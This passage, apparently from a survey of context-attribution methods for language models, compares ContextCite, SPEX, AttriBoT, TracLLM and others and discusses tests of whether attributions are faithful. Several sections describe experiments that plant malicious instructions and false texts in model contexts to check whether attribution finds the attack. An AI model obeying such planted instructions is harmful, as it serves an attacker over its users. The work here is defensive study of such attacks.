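In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B used a 98-sentence article to answer a question about Antarctic weather. After 32 runs, two sentences had weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest weight was 3.06. The effect of removing both sentences was close to the sum of their separate effects, as expected if the effects are linear.

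Thirty-two measurements are normally too few to determine 98 weights, but LASSO can succeed if only a few weights matter. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences and only logarithmically with the total number of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. In news summaries, 95% of statements had at most 11 relevant sentences, and in question answering, 95% had at most 6. These counts come from deleting one sentence at a time, so they leave out sentences that duplicate each other.

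The main experiment used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. HotpotQA has questions that combine several documents, TyDi QA has questions about a whole Wikipedia article, and CNN DailyMail has news stories to summarise. The experiment compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, average attention weight, gradient size, and the similarity in meaning between a sentence and the response. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all of them, both at finding the sentences whose removal most lowered the response's probability and at predicting the effects of random removals. The second test favours ContextCite because its surrogate is trained to predict those effects. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

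The fit varies widely around the average. For 16 random news summaries, each with 256 runs, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. For 16 questions from Natural Questions, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.96. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that users set aside a few removals to check the fit on their own prompt.

Another test was whether the top-scoring sentence was an instruction that an attacker had planted. For Llama-3-8B, the top-scoring sentence was the planted instruction in 90 of 91 successful attacks. For Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90% for handwritten attacks and 85% for computer-optimised ones, with about twenty attacks in each set. In one apparent miss, the top-scoring sentence was about a protester's self-immolation. The model refused to summarise that article even without the attack, so the attribution was probably right and the expected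 answer wrong.

Deleting a sentence can produce text unlike the model's training data, and it can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco," "he" refers to Charlie, but removing the middle sentence makes it refer to John.

### Equal scores for opposite situations

An ordinary least-squares fit to all eight subsets of the bridge example, without the LASSO penalty, gives 1 + 2A + 2B. The scores are 2, 2, 0, as with Shapley values, but the predictions are wrong everywhere:

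| How many of A and B are present | Actual f | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1 |
| one | 4 | 3 |
| both | 4 | 5 |

The fit's prediction is off by 1 for every subset. The squared errors sum to 8 and the squared deviations of f from its mean sum to 24, so the fit explains two thirds of the variance. No other choice of three weights and a constant does better.

Now suppose that the answer needs both sentences, as in the example about heights, so that f = 4AB. The methods score A and B as follows:

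| Method | Either sentence is enough | Both sentences are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Each source alone | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Least-squares fit | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Shapley values and linear fits avoid the misleading zeros, but they give the same scores in both columns, so a user who sees scores of 2 and 2 can't tell whether deleting one sentence would leave the answer unchanged or destroy it.

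More copies make the linear fit worse. With m interchangeable sentences, a fit over all subsets gives each a weight of 4/2ᵐ⁻¹ and explains m/(2ᵐ − 1) of the variance. For five copies, the weight is 0.25 and the fit explains 16% of the variance. With ten copies, only one subset in 1,024 lacks them all, so 32 random subsets have a 97% chance of all containing at least one copy. When they all do, the response's probability never changes, and all ten sentences score zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to fail when many sources carry the same information. The check they recommend would probably miss this failure, because the held-out subsets would also contain a copy.

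Adding a term for the pair fixes the two-sentence case. This interaction term is negative when the sources overlap, as in 4A + 4B − 4AB, which equals f in the bridge example. It is positive when they work together, as in 4AB. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film review "Her acting never fails to impress." Methods that give each word one score credit "never" and "fails" separately for making the review positive, although the effect comes from the pair.

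The difficulty is the number of possible interactions. A hundred sentences have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and *ProxySPEX* (2025) notes that an earlier general framework for scoring interactions does not scale past about 20 features. SPEX reaches about 1,000 by assuming that few interactions matter and searching for those directly. It writes f as a sum of products of signs. If a is −1 when A is present and +1 when it is absent, and b does the same for B, the bridge example becomes

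f = 3 − a − b − ab

This is the linear fit 1 + 2A + 2B plus a last term, which is the fit's error of 1 on every subset. SPEX chooses which sources to remove using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a damaged message. As the removals vary, each large term changes sign in its own pattern. SPEX decodes that pattern to identify the sources in the term, so it never has to list every combination.

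Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B. For long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the model's outputs when parts of the input were randomly masked up to 20% better than methods that give each source a single score. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary.

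Interactions can also suggest why a model made a mistake. GPT-4o mini usually failed a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Scores for individual words attributed the failure to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". This combination is characteristic of the original puzzle, which suggests that the model was answering that version instead.

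SPEX needs far more runs than ContextCite. Its published settings imply roughly 27,000 runs for 128 sources, and its successor, *ProxySPEX*, is meant to reduce this number. SPEX also assumes that few terms matter, which is false when the input contains heavy duplication. If ten sentences are interchangeable, writing their combined effect as a sum of products of signs takes 1,023 terms besides the constant, all equally small. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity, and a fact repeated throughout a long document is one such case.

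### Fewer and cheaper runs

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, speed up leave-one-out with techniques that an analyst can combine:

- **Caching.** Two inputs that begin with the same text need the same computation up to the first difference. Storing and reusing it saves about half the arithmetic, and in practice made attribution 1.6 times faster.
- **Scoring paragraphs first.** The program removes whole paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and scores sentences only within those. With 100 sentences in ten paragraphs, of which it keeps two, the model processes ten inputs of 90 sentences and twenty of 19, or 1,280 sentences in all. Plain leave-one-out processes 9,900.
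- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family computes how probable the large model's response is. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter version, and a 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88.
- **Pruning with the smaller model.** The small model discards unpromising sources, and the large model scores the rest.

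Together, these techniques made attribution more than 300 times faster in some settings, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. At equal accuracy, AttriBoT used far less compute than ContextCite. But accuracy here meant recovering the sources with the highest leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite does not try to estimate, so this result does not show that AttriBoT is better at finding causes.

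Scoring paragraphs first relies on the assumption that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA the two had a correlation of 0.97, so the assumption usually held there. It fails for the bridge example. If A and B are in different paragraphs, removing just one of the paragraphs changes nothing, so the program may discard both. If A and B are in the same paragraph, the program keeps that paragraph but then gives both sentences a score of zero.

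*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation in a different way. The method gradually reduces the attention a source receives and computes derivatives of several orders at the full prompt. The higher-order terms correct the gradient's linear prediction. By measuring these terms in random directions, the method estimates all the leave-one-out scores at once, and the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the length of the prompt. This guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly enough. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B fitted this condition, but the test had only 12 passages, and Liaw and colleagues removed the one containing the answer in the ordinary way. They note that computing every score exactly may be faster at this size.

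TracLLM looks for the K texts in the context that contributed most to the output. It divides the context into at most 2K groups, computes a Shapley value for each group, keeps the K groups with the highest values, splits each of them in half and repeats until each group holds one text. For a fixed K, the number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the number of texts. Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact Shapley values and a large enough K, the search finds every responsible text if any one of them is enough to produce the output, or if the output needs all of them.

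Their main experiments planted malicious text in long contexts and checked how much of what each method returned was malicious. In MuSiQue, a dataset of questions about long documents, they inserted the same instruction five times. In Natural Questions (NQ), they added five false texts to a database, each generally enough to cause the wrong answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue seconds | NQ precision | NQ seconds |
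|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Sampled Shapley | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

Leave-one-out fails, as the bridge example predicts, because four copies remain after each deletion. Running the model on each text alone ties with TracLLM on MuSiQue and nearly ties on NQ, with about a hundredth of the computation. It does this well largely because almost every planted text in the test works on its own. TracLLM's extra computation is easier to justify when an attack or an answer depends on several texts together.

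### Text outputs and access to the model

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, also work from coarse to fine. Their framework, MExGen, scores sentences or paragraphs, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. One of its scoring methods, C-LIME, fits a linear surrogate like ContextCite's but removes only a few units at a time. This keeps the altered inputs closer to the original, but if a fact appears in more units than C-LIME removes at once, the method never tests the model without that fact.

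MExGen's methods did better than PartitionSHAP, a standard Shapley tool, on seven of eight pairings of model and dataset, as measured by how much the output changed when the highest-ranked text was removed. Plain leave-one-out was close behind MExGen's best method on all eight. Its poor results in the TracLLM experiments therefore seem to reflect the planted duplicates more than a general weakness, and results from one kind of test may not carry over to the other.

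Leave-one-out, Shapley values and ContextCite need the probability of a fixed response under each altered input, but not the model's weights. Some commercial services return only text. For these services, MExGen generates a new response to each altered input and measures how similar it is to the original response. It can compare embeddings of the two responses or use BERTScore, which compares their words in context. TracLLM can do the same with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences.

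Similarity between responses is a different quantity from probability, and the two can give different scores. For summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, scores from the text-only measures had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with scores from log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where they are available, because the resulting explanations held up best when tested with a different measure. However, when they showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners, who were judging plausibility rather than faithfulness, 64% preferred the BERTScore version and 31% the log-probability version.

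Asking the model to rank the parts of its own input also needs only text. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, came close to MExGen's best method on CNN DailyMail (13.5 versus 14.1) but was further behind on XSum, another news dataset (10.5 versus 12.7).

Other methods need more access to the model. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time instead of deleting the token, and scores the token by how much the output's probability falls. It uses the most noise that can be added to the most sensitive token without changing the prediction, so that the inputs stay close to familiar text. Noiser beat nine other methods on average in each of three tasks. However, the test blanked out parts of embeddings in proportion to the scores, which is more like adding noise than deleting words, so it may have favoured Noiser.

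| Access to the explained model | Methods |
|---|---|
| Weights or internal activations | Noiser, the sketching method of Liaw and colleagues, AttriBoT's caching |
| Probability of a given response | leave-one-out, Shapley values, ContextCite, TracLLM, MExGen with log-probabilities |
| Generated text only | MExGen with a similarity measure, TracLLM with BLEU |

AttriBoT's smaller-model technique is hard to place in the table because the large model only supplies the response, while the small one computes all the probabilities. An analyst could therefore use it on a closed model, but only with an open model that responds to removals in much the same way. The high correlations that Liu and colleagues measured were between models of the same family.

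## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Researchers can rarely check attribution scores against what actually influenced the model's output, so they usually remove the text that a method scored highly and measure how much the output changes. This test favours methods that compute their scores from the same kind of removal, and it runs the model on damaged text, to which the model may respond erratically. Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by retraining the model on damaged inputs, by comparing several kinds of removal, and by planting a cue whose influence they know in advance.

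### Four measures based on removal

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures. The top-k drop is the fall in the response's log-probability when the k highest-scoring sources are missing:

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k sources, Q)

A larger drop in the response's probability when the top-scoring sources are removed indicates a more faithful attribution. This measure depends only on which sources score highest, whereas the linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses all the scores. To compute the LDS, an analyst draws random subsets of the sources, adds up the scores in each subset, and runs the model on each subset to get the probability of the original response. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities.

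The table gives both measures for four possible sets of scores in the bridge example, with the LDS computed over all eight subsets.

| Scores for A, B, C | Top-1 drop | Top-2 drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.82 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 or 0, depending on how the tie breaks | 0.58 |
| 0, 0, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 or 0, depending on how the ties break | undefined |

The top-1 drop is zero in every row, even where the sentence about grey paint gets all the credit, because no single removal changes f. The LDS separates the rows, but no set of scores can raise it to 1. That would require the same sum for A alone, for B alone and for both together, which is possible only if A and B both score zero. The LDS also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so 200, 200, 0 would get the same LDS as 2, 2, 0.

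Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from text classification, where a 2020 benchmark called ERASER made them standard. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, define them for a set E of highlighted tokens, an input x and the class ŷ that the model predicts:

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without E)

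sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | E alone)

A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important tokens should lower the model's confidence. It should have low sufficiency, despite the measure's name, because keeping only the important tokens should nearly preserve that confidence. Hase and colleagues average each measure over several sizes of E, from 5% to 50% of the tokens.

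Suppose an explanation of the bridge answer highlights only sentence A, and we use f in place of the probability. Keeping only A leaves f at 4, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible value. Removing A also leaves f at 4, so comprehensiveness is 0, a poor value. If the answer needed both sentences, both measures would be 4, which is poor for sufficiency and good for comprehensiveness. Reporting the two measures together therefore distinguishes duplicated evidence from jointly necessary evidence. Shapley values can't distinguish them here because they are 2 and 2 in both cases.

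### Methods that resemble the test

No method can score higher than exact leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out by definition ranks first the source whose removal causes the largest drop. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call leave-one-out an oracle for that measure. ContextCite has a similar advantage on the LDS because it fits its scores to random removals.

Trinh and colleagues found this pattern when they compared four methods on three models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) and three datasets. ContextCite had the highest LDS in all nine combinations. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had the largest top-1 drop in all six combinations that used a Qwen model. On Llama-3-8B, however, ContextCite also had a larger top-1 drop than AttriBoT (64.2 versus 38.9 on TyDi QA). Exact leave-one-out could not have had a smaller top-1 drop than ContextCite, so AttriBoT's approximations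 presumably missed the most influential source. AttriBoT's advantage also shrank for larger k. On Qwen3-32B, ContextCite had a larger top-3 drop than AttriBoT on two of the three datasets.

If explanations are judged only by their score on one of these measures, the best method is to search for the explanation with the highest score. Hase and colleagues did this for sufficiency and comprehensiveness on six text-classification datasets. Their search starts from several random sets of tokens and improves each by small changes. With equal computing budgets, it beat the next-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness. None of the other methods, which included LIME and Integrated Gradients, consistently beat a search that tried random sets of tokens.

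This circularity is harmless if the user wants to know what deleting the text would do, because the drop measures that effect and a method that predicts it well is a good method. The circularity matters when researchers use the drop as evidence of what the model relied on, or to rank methods that define importance differently.

Trinh and colleagues also counted correct answers instead of measuring probabilities. They checked how much accuracy the model kept with only the top-scoring passages, and how much it lost without them. TracLLM, which had not led on the top-1 drop or the LDS in any of the nine combinations, did best in seven of nine settings. The questions came from a different dataset, so the change of measure may not fully explain TracLLM's better results. Counting correct answers still relies on removing text.

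### Lost information or unfamiliar input

Removing part of an input can change the output because the model has lost information it was using, or because what remains is unlike anything in its training data. The second effect can be large in image classifiers. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% on intact images to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still in the images, so the first classifier failed mainly because it had never seen images like these.

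Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. Hase and colleagues agree that it is serious but dispute the usual account of it. They argue that the cause of a drop is clear for any single trained model, because the output changed when part of the input was replaced. A model trained on such inputs would be a different model. They object instead that people expect an attribution to reflect what a model learned from its data, but the model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights.

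Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. An analyst scores each word by replacing it with the mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Every score therefore depends on an output that the data did not determine. With invented numbers, suppose that two training runs both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90. The word's score, which is the drop in probability, is 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about "good". Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because what the explanations convey differs from what readers expect. They propose including inputs with missing tokens in training.

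The same objection applies to all four measures above. It probably matters more when a test keeps only a tenth of the words than when an analyst deletes one document from a long prompt, which leaves ordinary prose.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their retraining experiment into a benchmark called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Use an attribution method to score every pixel in the training and test images.
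2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts in the method's favour, because the method found information that the new network could not replace.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters with a small artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features carried information about the label. They tested a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed high until they began to remove the useful ones.

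On three large image datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image did much better.

ROAR tests a different network from the one that the attribution explains. It can also penalise correct scores when information is duplicated. If a method removes sentence A from every bridge question, the retrained model can learn to read the date from B and keep its accuracy, even if the original model read only A. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They suggest removing increasing shares of the input and looking for the point at which the last copy of the information disappears. Retraining a large language model for every method and every share would also take far too much compute.

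Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a flaw in the ROAR benchmark that affects even small networks. Blurring an attribution map uses no information about the model, so it cannot make the map more informative about it. Yet blurring maps before running the benchmark improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the result on ROAD, a later variant, in 78 of 81.

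Blurred maps seem to do better on ROAR because they remove connected patches, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, the retrained network reached 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% after a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither removal depended on the model. A method can therefore do well on ROAR without identifying what the original network used, either by removing pixels that are informative about the label or just by removing pixels in large pieces.

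### Two kinds of removal, two verdicts

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and varies how tokens are removed. It keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deletes the rest or replaces them with tokens drawn from other examples, then does the same for 50 random sets of tokens of equal size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the original prediction than the high-scoring tokens do. *ICE* counts a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness and one below 50% as worse than random.

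In one example, a model gives the review "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty review 0.50. An attribution highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the score to 0.72, which preserves 79% of the full review's gain over the empty one ((0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50)), with a win rate of 92%. Filling the gaps with other tokens instead gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61 and preserves only 39% of the gain, with a win rate of 68%.

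Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English classification tasks. For attention, switching between deletion and replacement moved 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task across the 55% line. The largest gap was for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On the same task, Qwen 2.5 had a win rate of about 77% with both. Neither kind of removal consistently gave a higher win rate. On long film reviews, replacement usually did, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little that resembles a review.

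The test results also varied with the language and the prompt. With deletion, attention scores for GPT-2 had a win rate of 15.8% on French reviews and 65.4% on Hindi ones, but the datasets differ in content as well as language, so the gap can't be attributed to language alone. On French translations of English reviews, the win rate was 37.6%. Rewording GPT-2's instruction raised the win rate on short English reviews from 43.4% to 72.7%.

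With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50% against random tokens, most of them for gradient scores. Some, such as 49.4% and 49.6%, were so close to 50% that "no better than random" is a fairer description than "worse". Basu and Chakraborty also applied the comparison to individual steps in models' written reasoning. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama answered common-sense questions, the steps under test had a high comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19%, because removing random steps usually did as much damage or more.

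If both kinds of removal lead to the same conclusion, it is more credible but still not proven, since "gorgeous seductive" and "gorgeous a seductive an" are both unnatural. The win rate also handles duplicates badly. In the bridge example, an explanation that highlights only A preserves the whole prediction. A randomly chosen sentence is equally likely to be A, B or C, and only C does worse. Because ties do not count as wins, this perfectly sufficient explanation has a win rate of 33%, which counts as worse than random.

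### Agreement without validity

Two separate things can therefore go wrong with an attribution: it can mispredict the effect of a removal, or the removal can produce an input for which training never prepared the model. The first breaks agreement and the second breaks validity, the two conditions that Madsen and colleagues set. Both are relative to a stated family of interventions, such as removing any single sentence. Let Δ be the measured change in the output's logit after an intervention and Δ̂ the change that the scores predict. Agreement requires

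|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for every intervention in the family, where ξ is the tolerance.

Either condition can hold without the other. Leave-one-out measures the effects of single removals directly, so it agrees with them exactly, but those removals may be invalid. When a model was trained on inputs with missing tokens, the removals can be valid while gradient scores predict their effects badly.

The top-k drop and the LDS come close to testing agreement, but neither checks whether predicted and measured changes match in size. ROAR makes the removals valid, but it tests a new model instead of the original. *ICE* compares two kinds of removal, which can reveal a problem with validity but cannot establish that the removals are valid.

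The choice of interventions matters as much as the tolerance. In the bridge example, scores of 0, 0, 0 match the effect of every single removal exactly but are off by 4 when A and B are removed together. Scores of 2, 2, 0 are exact for the pair but off by 2 for A alone and for B alone. No set of scores has a small error on all three removals. If A and B have scores a and b, the errors are a for removing A, b for removing B, and 4 − a − b for removing both. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 4/3 or more, which is a third of the whole effect. Training the model on every possible removal would not remove this limit.

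### Planted shortcuts

Instead of using removal as the reference, researchers can make the model rely on features they already know. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) did this with text classifiers. The researchers added examples to a dataset and used special tokens, absent from the original text, to determine the labels of those examples. In the simplest version, one token meant a positive label and another meant a negative one. In a harder version, a token counted only if a second special token was also present. In a third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

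They then verified that the classifier used the shortcut. On a test set where only the special tokens predicted the label, it scored close to 100%, while a classifier trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. A faithful attribution method should therefore give the special tokens the highest scores. Precision is the share of the top one or two places that these tokens occupy. The table gives the range of precision over three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word.

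| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, average of the entries | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients on logits, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered inputs | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

Details that papers often treat as minor had large effects. Averaging BERT's gradient instead of taking its length turned the best method into one of the worst. Success on an easy shortcut also did not guarantee success on a harder one. For the LSTM, input times gradient was perfect when the shortcut was a single token but fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the shortcut needed two tokens.

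The ranking does not carry over to other models. The plain gradient was the best method here for BERT, but it was close to random when Jantsch and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B by removing tokens. The tests and the models both differ, so it is unclear which difference is responsible. Planted shortcuts are also unusually simple, since a single token that determines the answer is easier to find than evidence spread over a page. They establish which token should rank first, but not how large its score should be.

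Researchers can run a similar test on current language models by planting instructions in the context. When such an attack succeeds, they know which text caused the output. ContextCite and TracLLM were both tested this way. But the planted instruction is only one strong influence, so the test does not show how a method ranks the ordinary sentences around it.

A related weakness is that a test containing only influential text cannot detect false alarms. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) addresses this by giving a model external information that points towards an answer, then comparing the model's statement of what it relied on with the measured influence of each piece. An omission is an influential piece that the model left out, and a false attribution is a piece that it named but that had no influence. The paper reports both error rates, so a model cannot do well by naming everything or nothing.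 An analyst could compute the same rates for numerical scores after choosing a threshold. But this design again requires intervention to establish the reference, because a model may not use the information it is given.

### A limit on what scores can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the scores do not contain the answers to some questions, so no test could certify them for those questions. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

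The question is how the output behaves when one feature changes slightly around its actual value, for example whether it rises or falls. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

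Suppose that a user looks at the scores and decides between two possible behaviours. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly under each one, for the least favourable model that fits it. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin achieves equality. The scores therefore guarantee nothing better than guessing.

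A model with one feature shows why. Let the feature's value be 1 and the baseline 0. In one model, the output equals the feature. In another, the output rises from 0 with slope 1.5 until the feature reaches 0.8, then falls with slope −1, from 1.2 to 1. A complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models, because both outputs go from 0 to 1. But a small increase in the feature raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second. The general proof extends this to more features. It keeps the behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function further away to give the score any desired value. Linearity ensures that the other features do not interfere.

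The guarantee concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, which makes sense because the predictions were about small changes. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

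The theorem does not show that attribution scores are meaningless. It does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete and which Bilodeau and colleagues prove are reliable for small enough changes. It also does not directly cover sentences that are either present or absent, because there are no values in between. A similar problem still arises with such sentences, because the Shapley values in the bridge example are the same whether either sentence is enough on its own or both are needed.

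Two other results concern duplicated information more directly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups. In the bridge example, treating A and B as one source gives that source a score of 4, whether the analyst removes it or presents it alone. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features that carry the same information can be faithful, stable and complete. This is because equally good models can rely on different features. One model might read the date from A and another from B, so a ranking that is faithful to each has to change between them. This is less of a problem when explaining one particular model.

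### Running the specific test

A user with a specific question can often answer it by running the model, without using attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this approach for testing whether the output is sensitive to a feature. The user tries random values of the feature and concludes that the model is sensitive if any of them changes the output enough. If the user knows a limit on how steeply the output can change, the chance of missing a real effect shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

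Questions about a prompt can take much less computation to answer. A user can check whether the model still answers "1932" without sentence A by running it once more, and can test the removal of A and B together with another run. When there are too many combinations to try, attribution scores can help the user choose which removals to test. The user can then measure those effects directly instead of trusting the scores to predict them.

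Running the model directly solves the problem of agreement but not the problem of validity, so the user still has to choose a sensible change. Deleting both sentences about the opening date tests how the model answers without the date in the prompt. To test whether the model took the date from the text, the user can change 1932 to 1931 in both sentences, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates in retrieved passages. The prompt stays complete and grammatical, and an answer of "1931" shows that the model followed the text.

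## When the model already knows what the document says

If a model learned a fact in training, removing a passage that states that fact hardly changes the answer's probability. A passage that fully supports the answer can therefore get a removal score near zero.

### Zeros for relevant and irrelevant sentences

Suppose a second model, unlike the one in the bridge example, learned in training that the bridge opened in 1932. We still measure f from the log-probability that the first model gives "1932" with no sentences. For the second model, f is 4 whether it sees all three sentences, some of them, or none.

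Removing any combination of sources now leaves f at 4. Leave-one-out, single-source runs and Shapley values therefore all give A, B and C scores of zero, and a linear fit has a constant of 4 and three zero weights. Gradients are zero because f is flat, and Integrated Gradients with an empty baseline must give scores that add up to zero. Relevance propagation can still give nonzero scores. If the network computes 4 × min(A + B + K, 1), where K = 1 stands for the stored fact, the propagation rules assign 4/3 to each of A, B and K, although deleting A and B would not change f.

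If the model already partly knows the date, the same sentences get lower scores for the same answer. If f is 3 with no sentences and 4 with A, B or both, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, compared with 2, 2 and 0 for the model that had never learned the date.

Sentence A scores zero because deleting it does not affect the output, but it is still relevant, since it states the answer. Sentence C, which is about grey paint, also scores zero. Trinh and colleagues give an example in which a user asks about a function in an old version of the library pandas. The supplied documentation confirms that the function exists in that version, but the model may have already learned this, so the passage can get a low score. A system that discards low-scoring passages would then throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

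Running the model once more with no context shows whether knowledge stored in its weights could explain the zeros. If the answer stays about as probable, the model can produce it without the documents. This run cannot distinguish A from C, so the user also needs a corroborative check of whether each sentence supports the answer.

### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually can't tell which passages repeat something a model has learned. Trinh and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a known cybersecurity corpus and keeping a second corpus out of the training. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

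Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 of these questions, each with six context segments. For each question, a retrieval system found candidate passages in both corpora, and GPT-4o picked the three most relevant from each. Segments from the fine-tuning corpus are labeled "in-weight", and those from the other corpus "in-context". GPT-4o then joined the shuffled segments into one readable document.

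The study tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. Trinh and colleagues class all four as removal-based, but their version of TokenShapley computes Shapley-style values without rerunning the model on shortened text. It uses the similarity between the model's internal states at the response tokens and at the context tokens.

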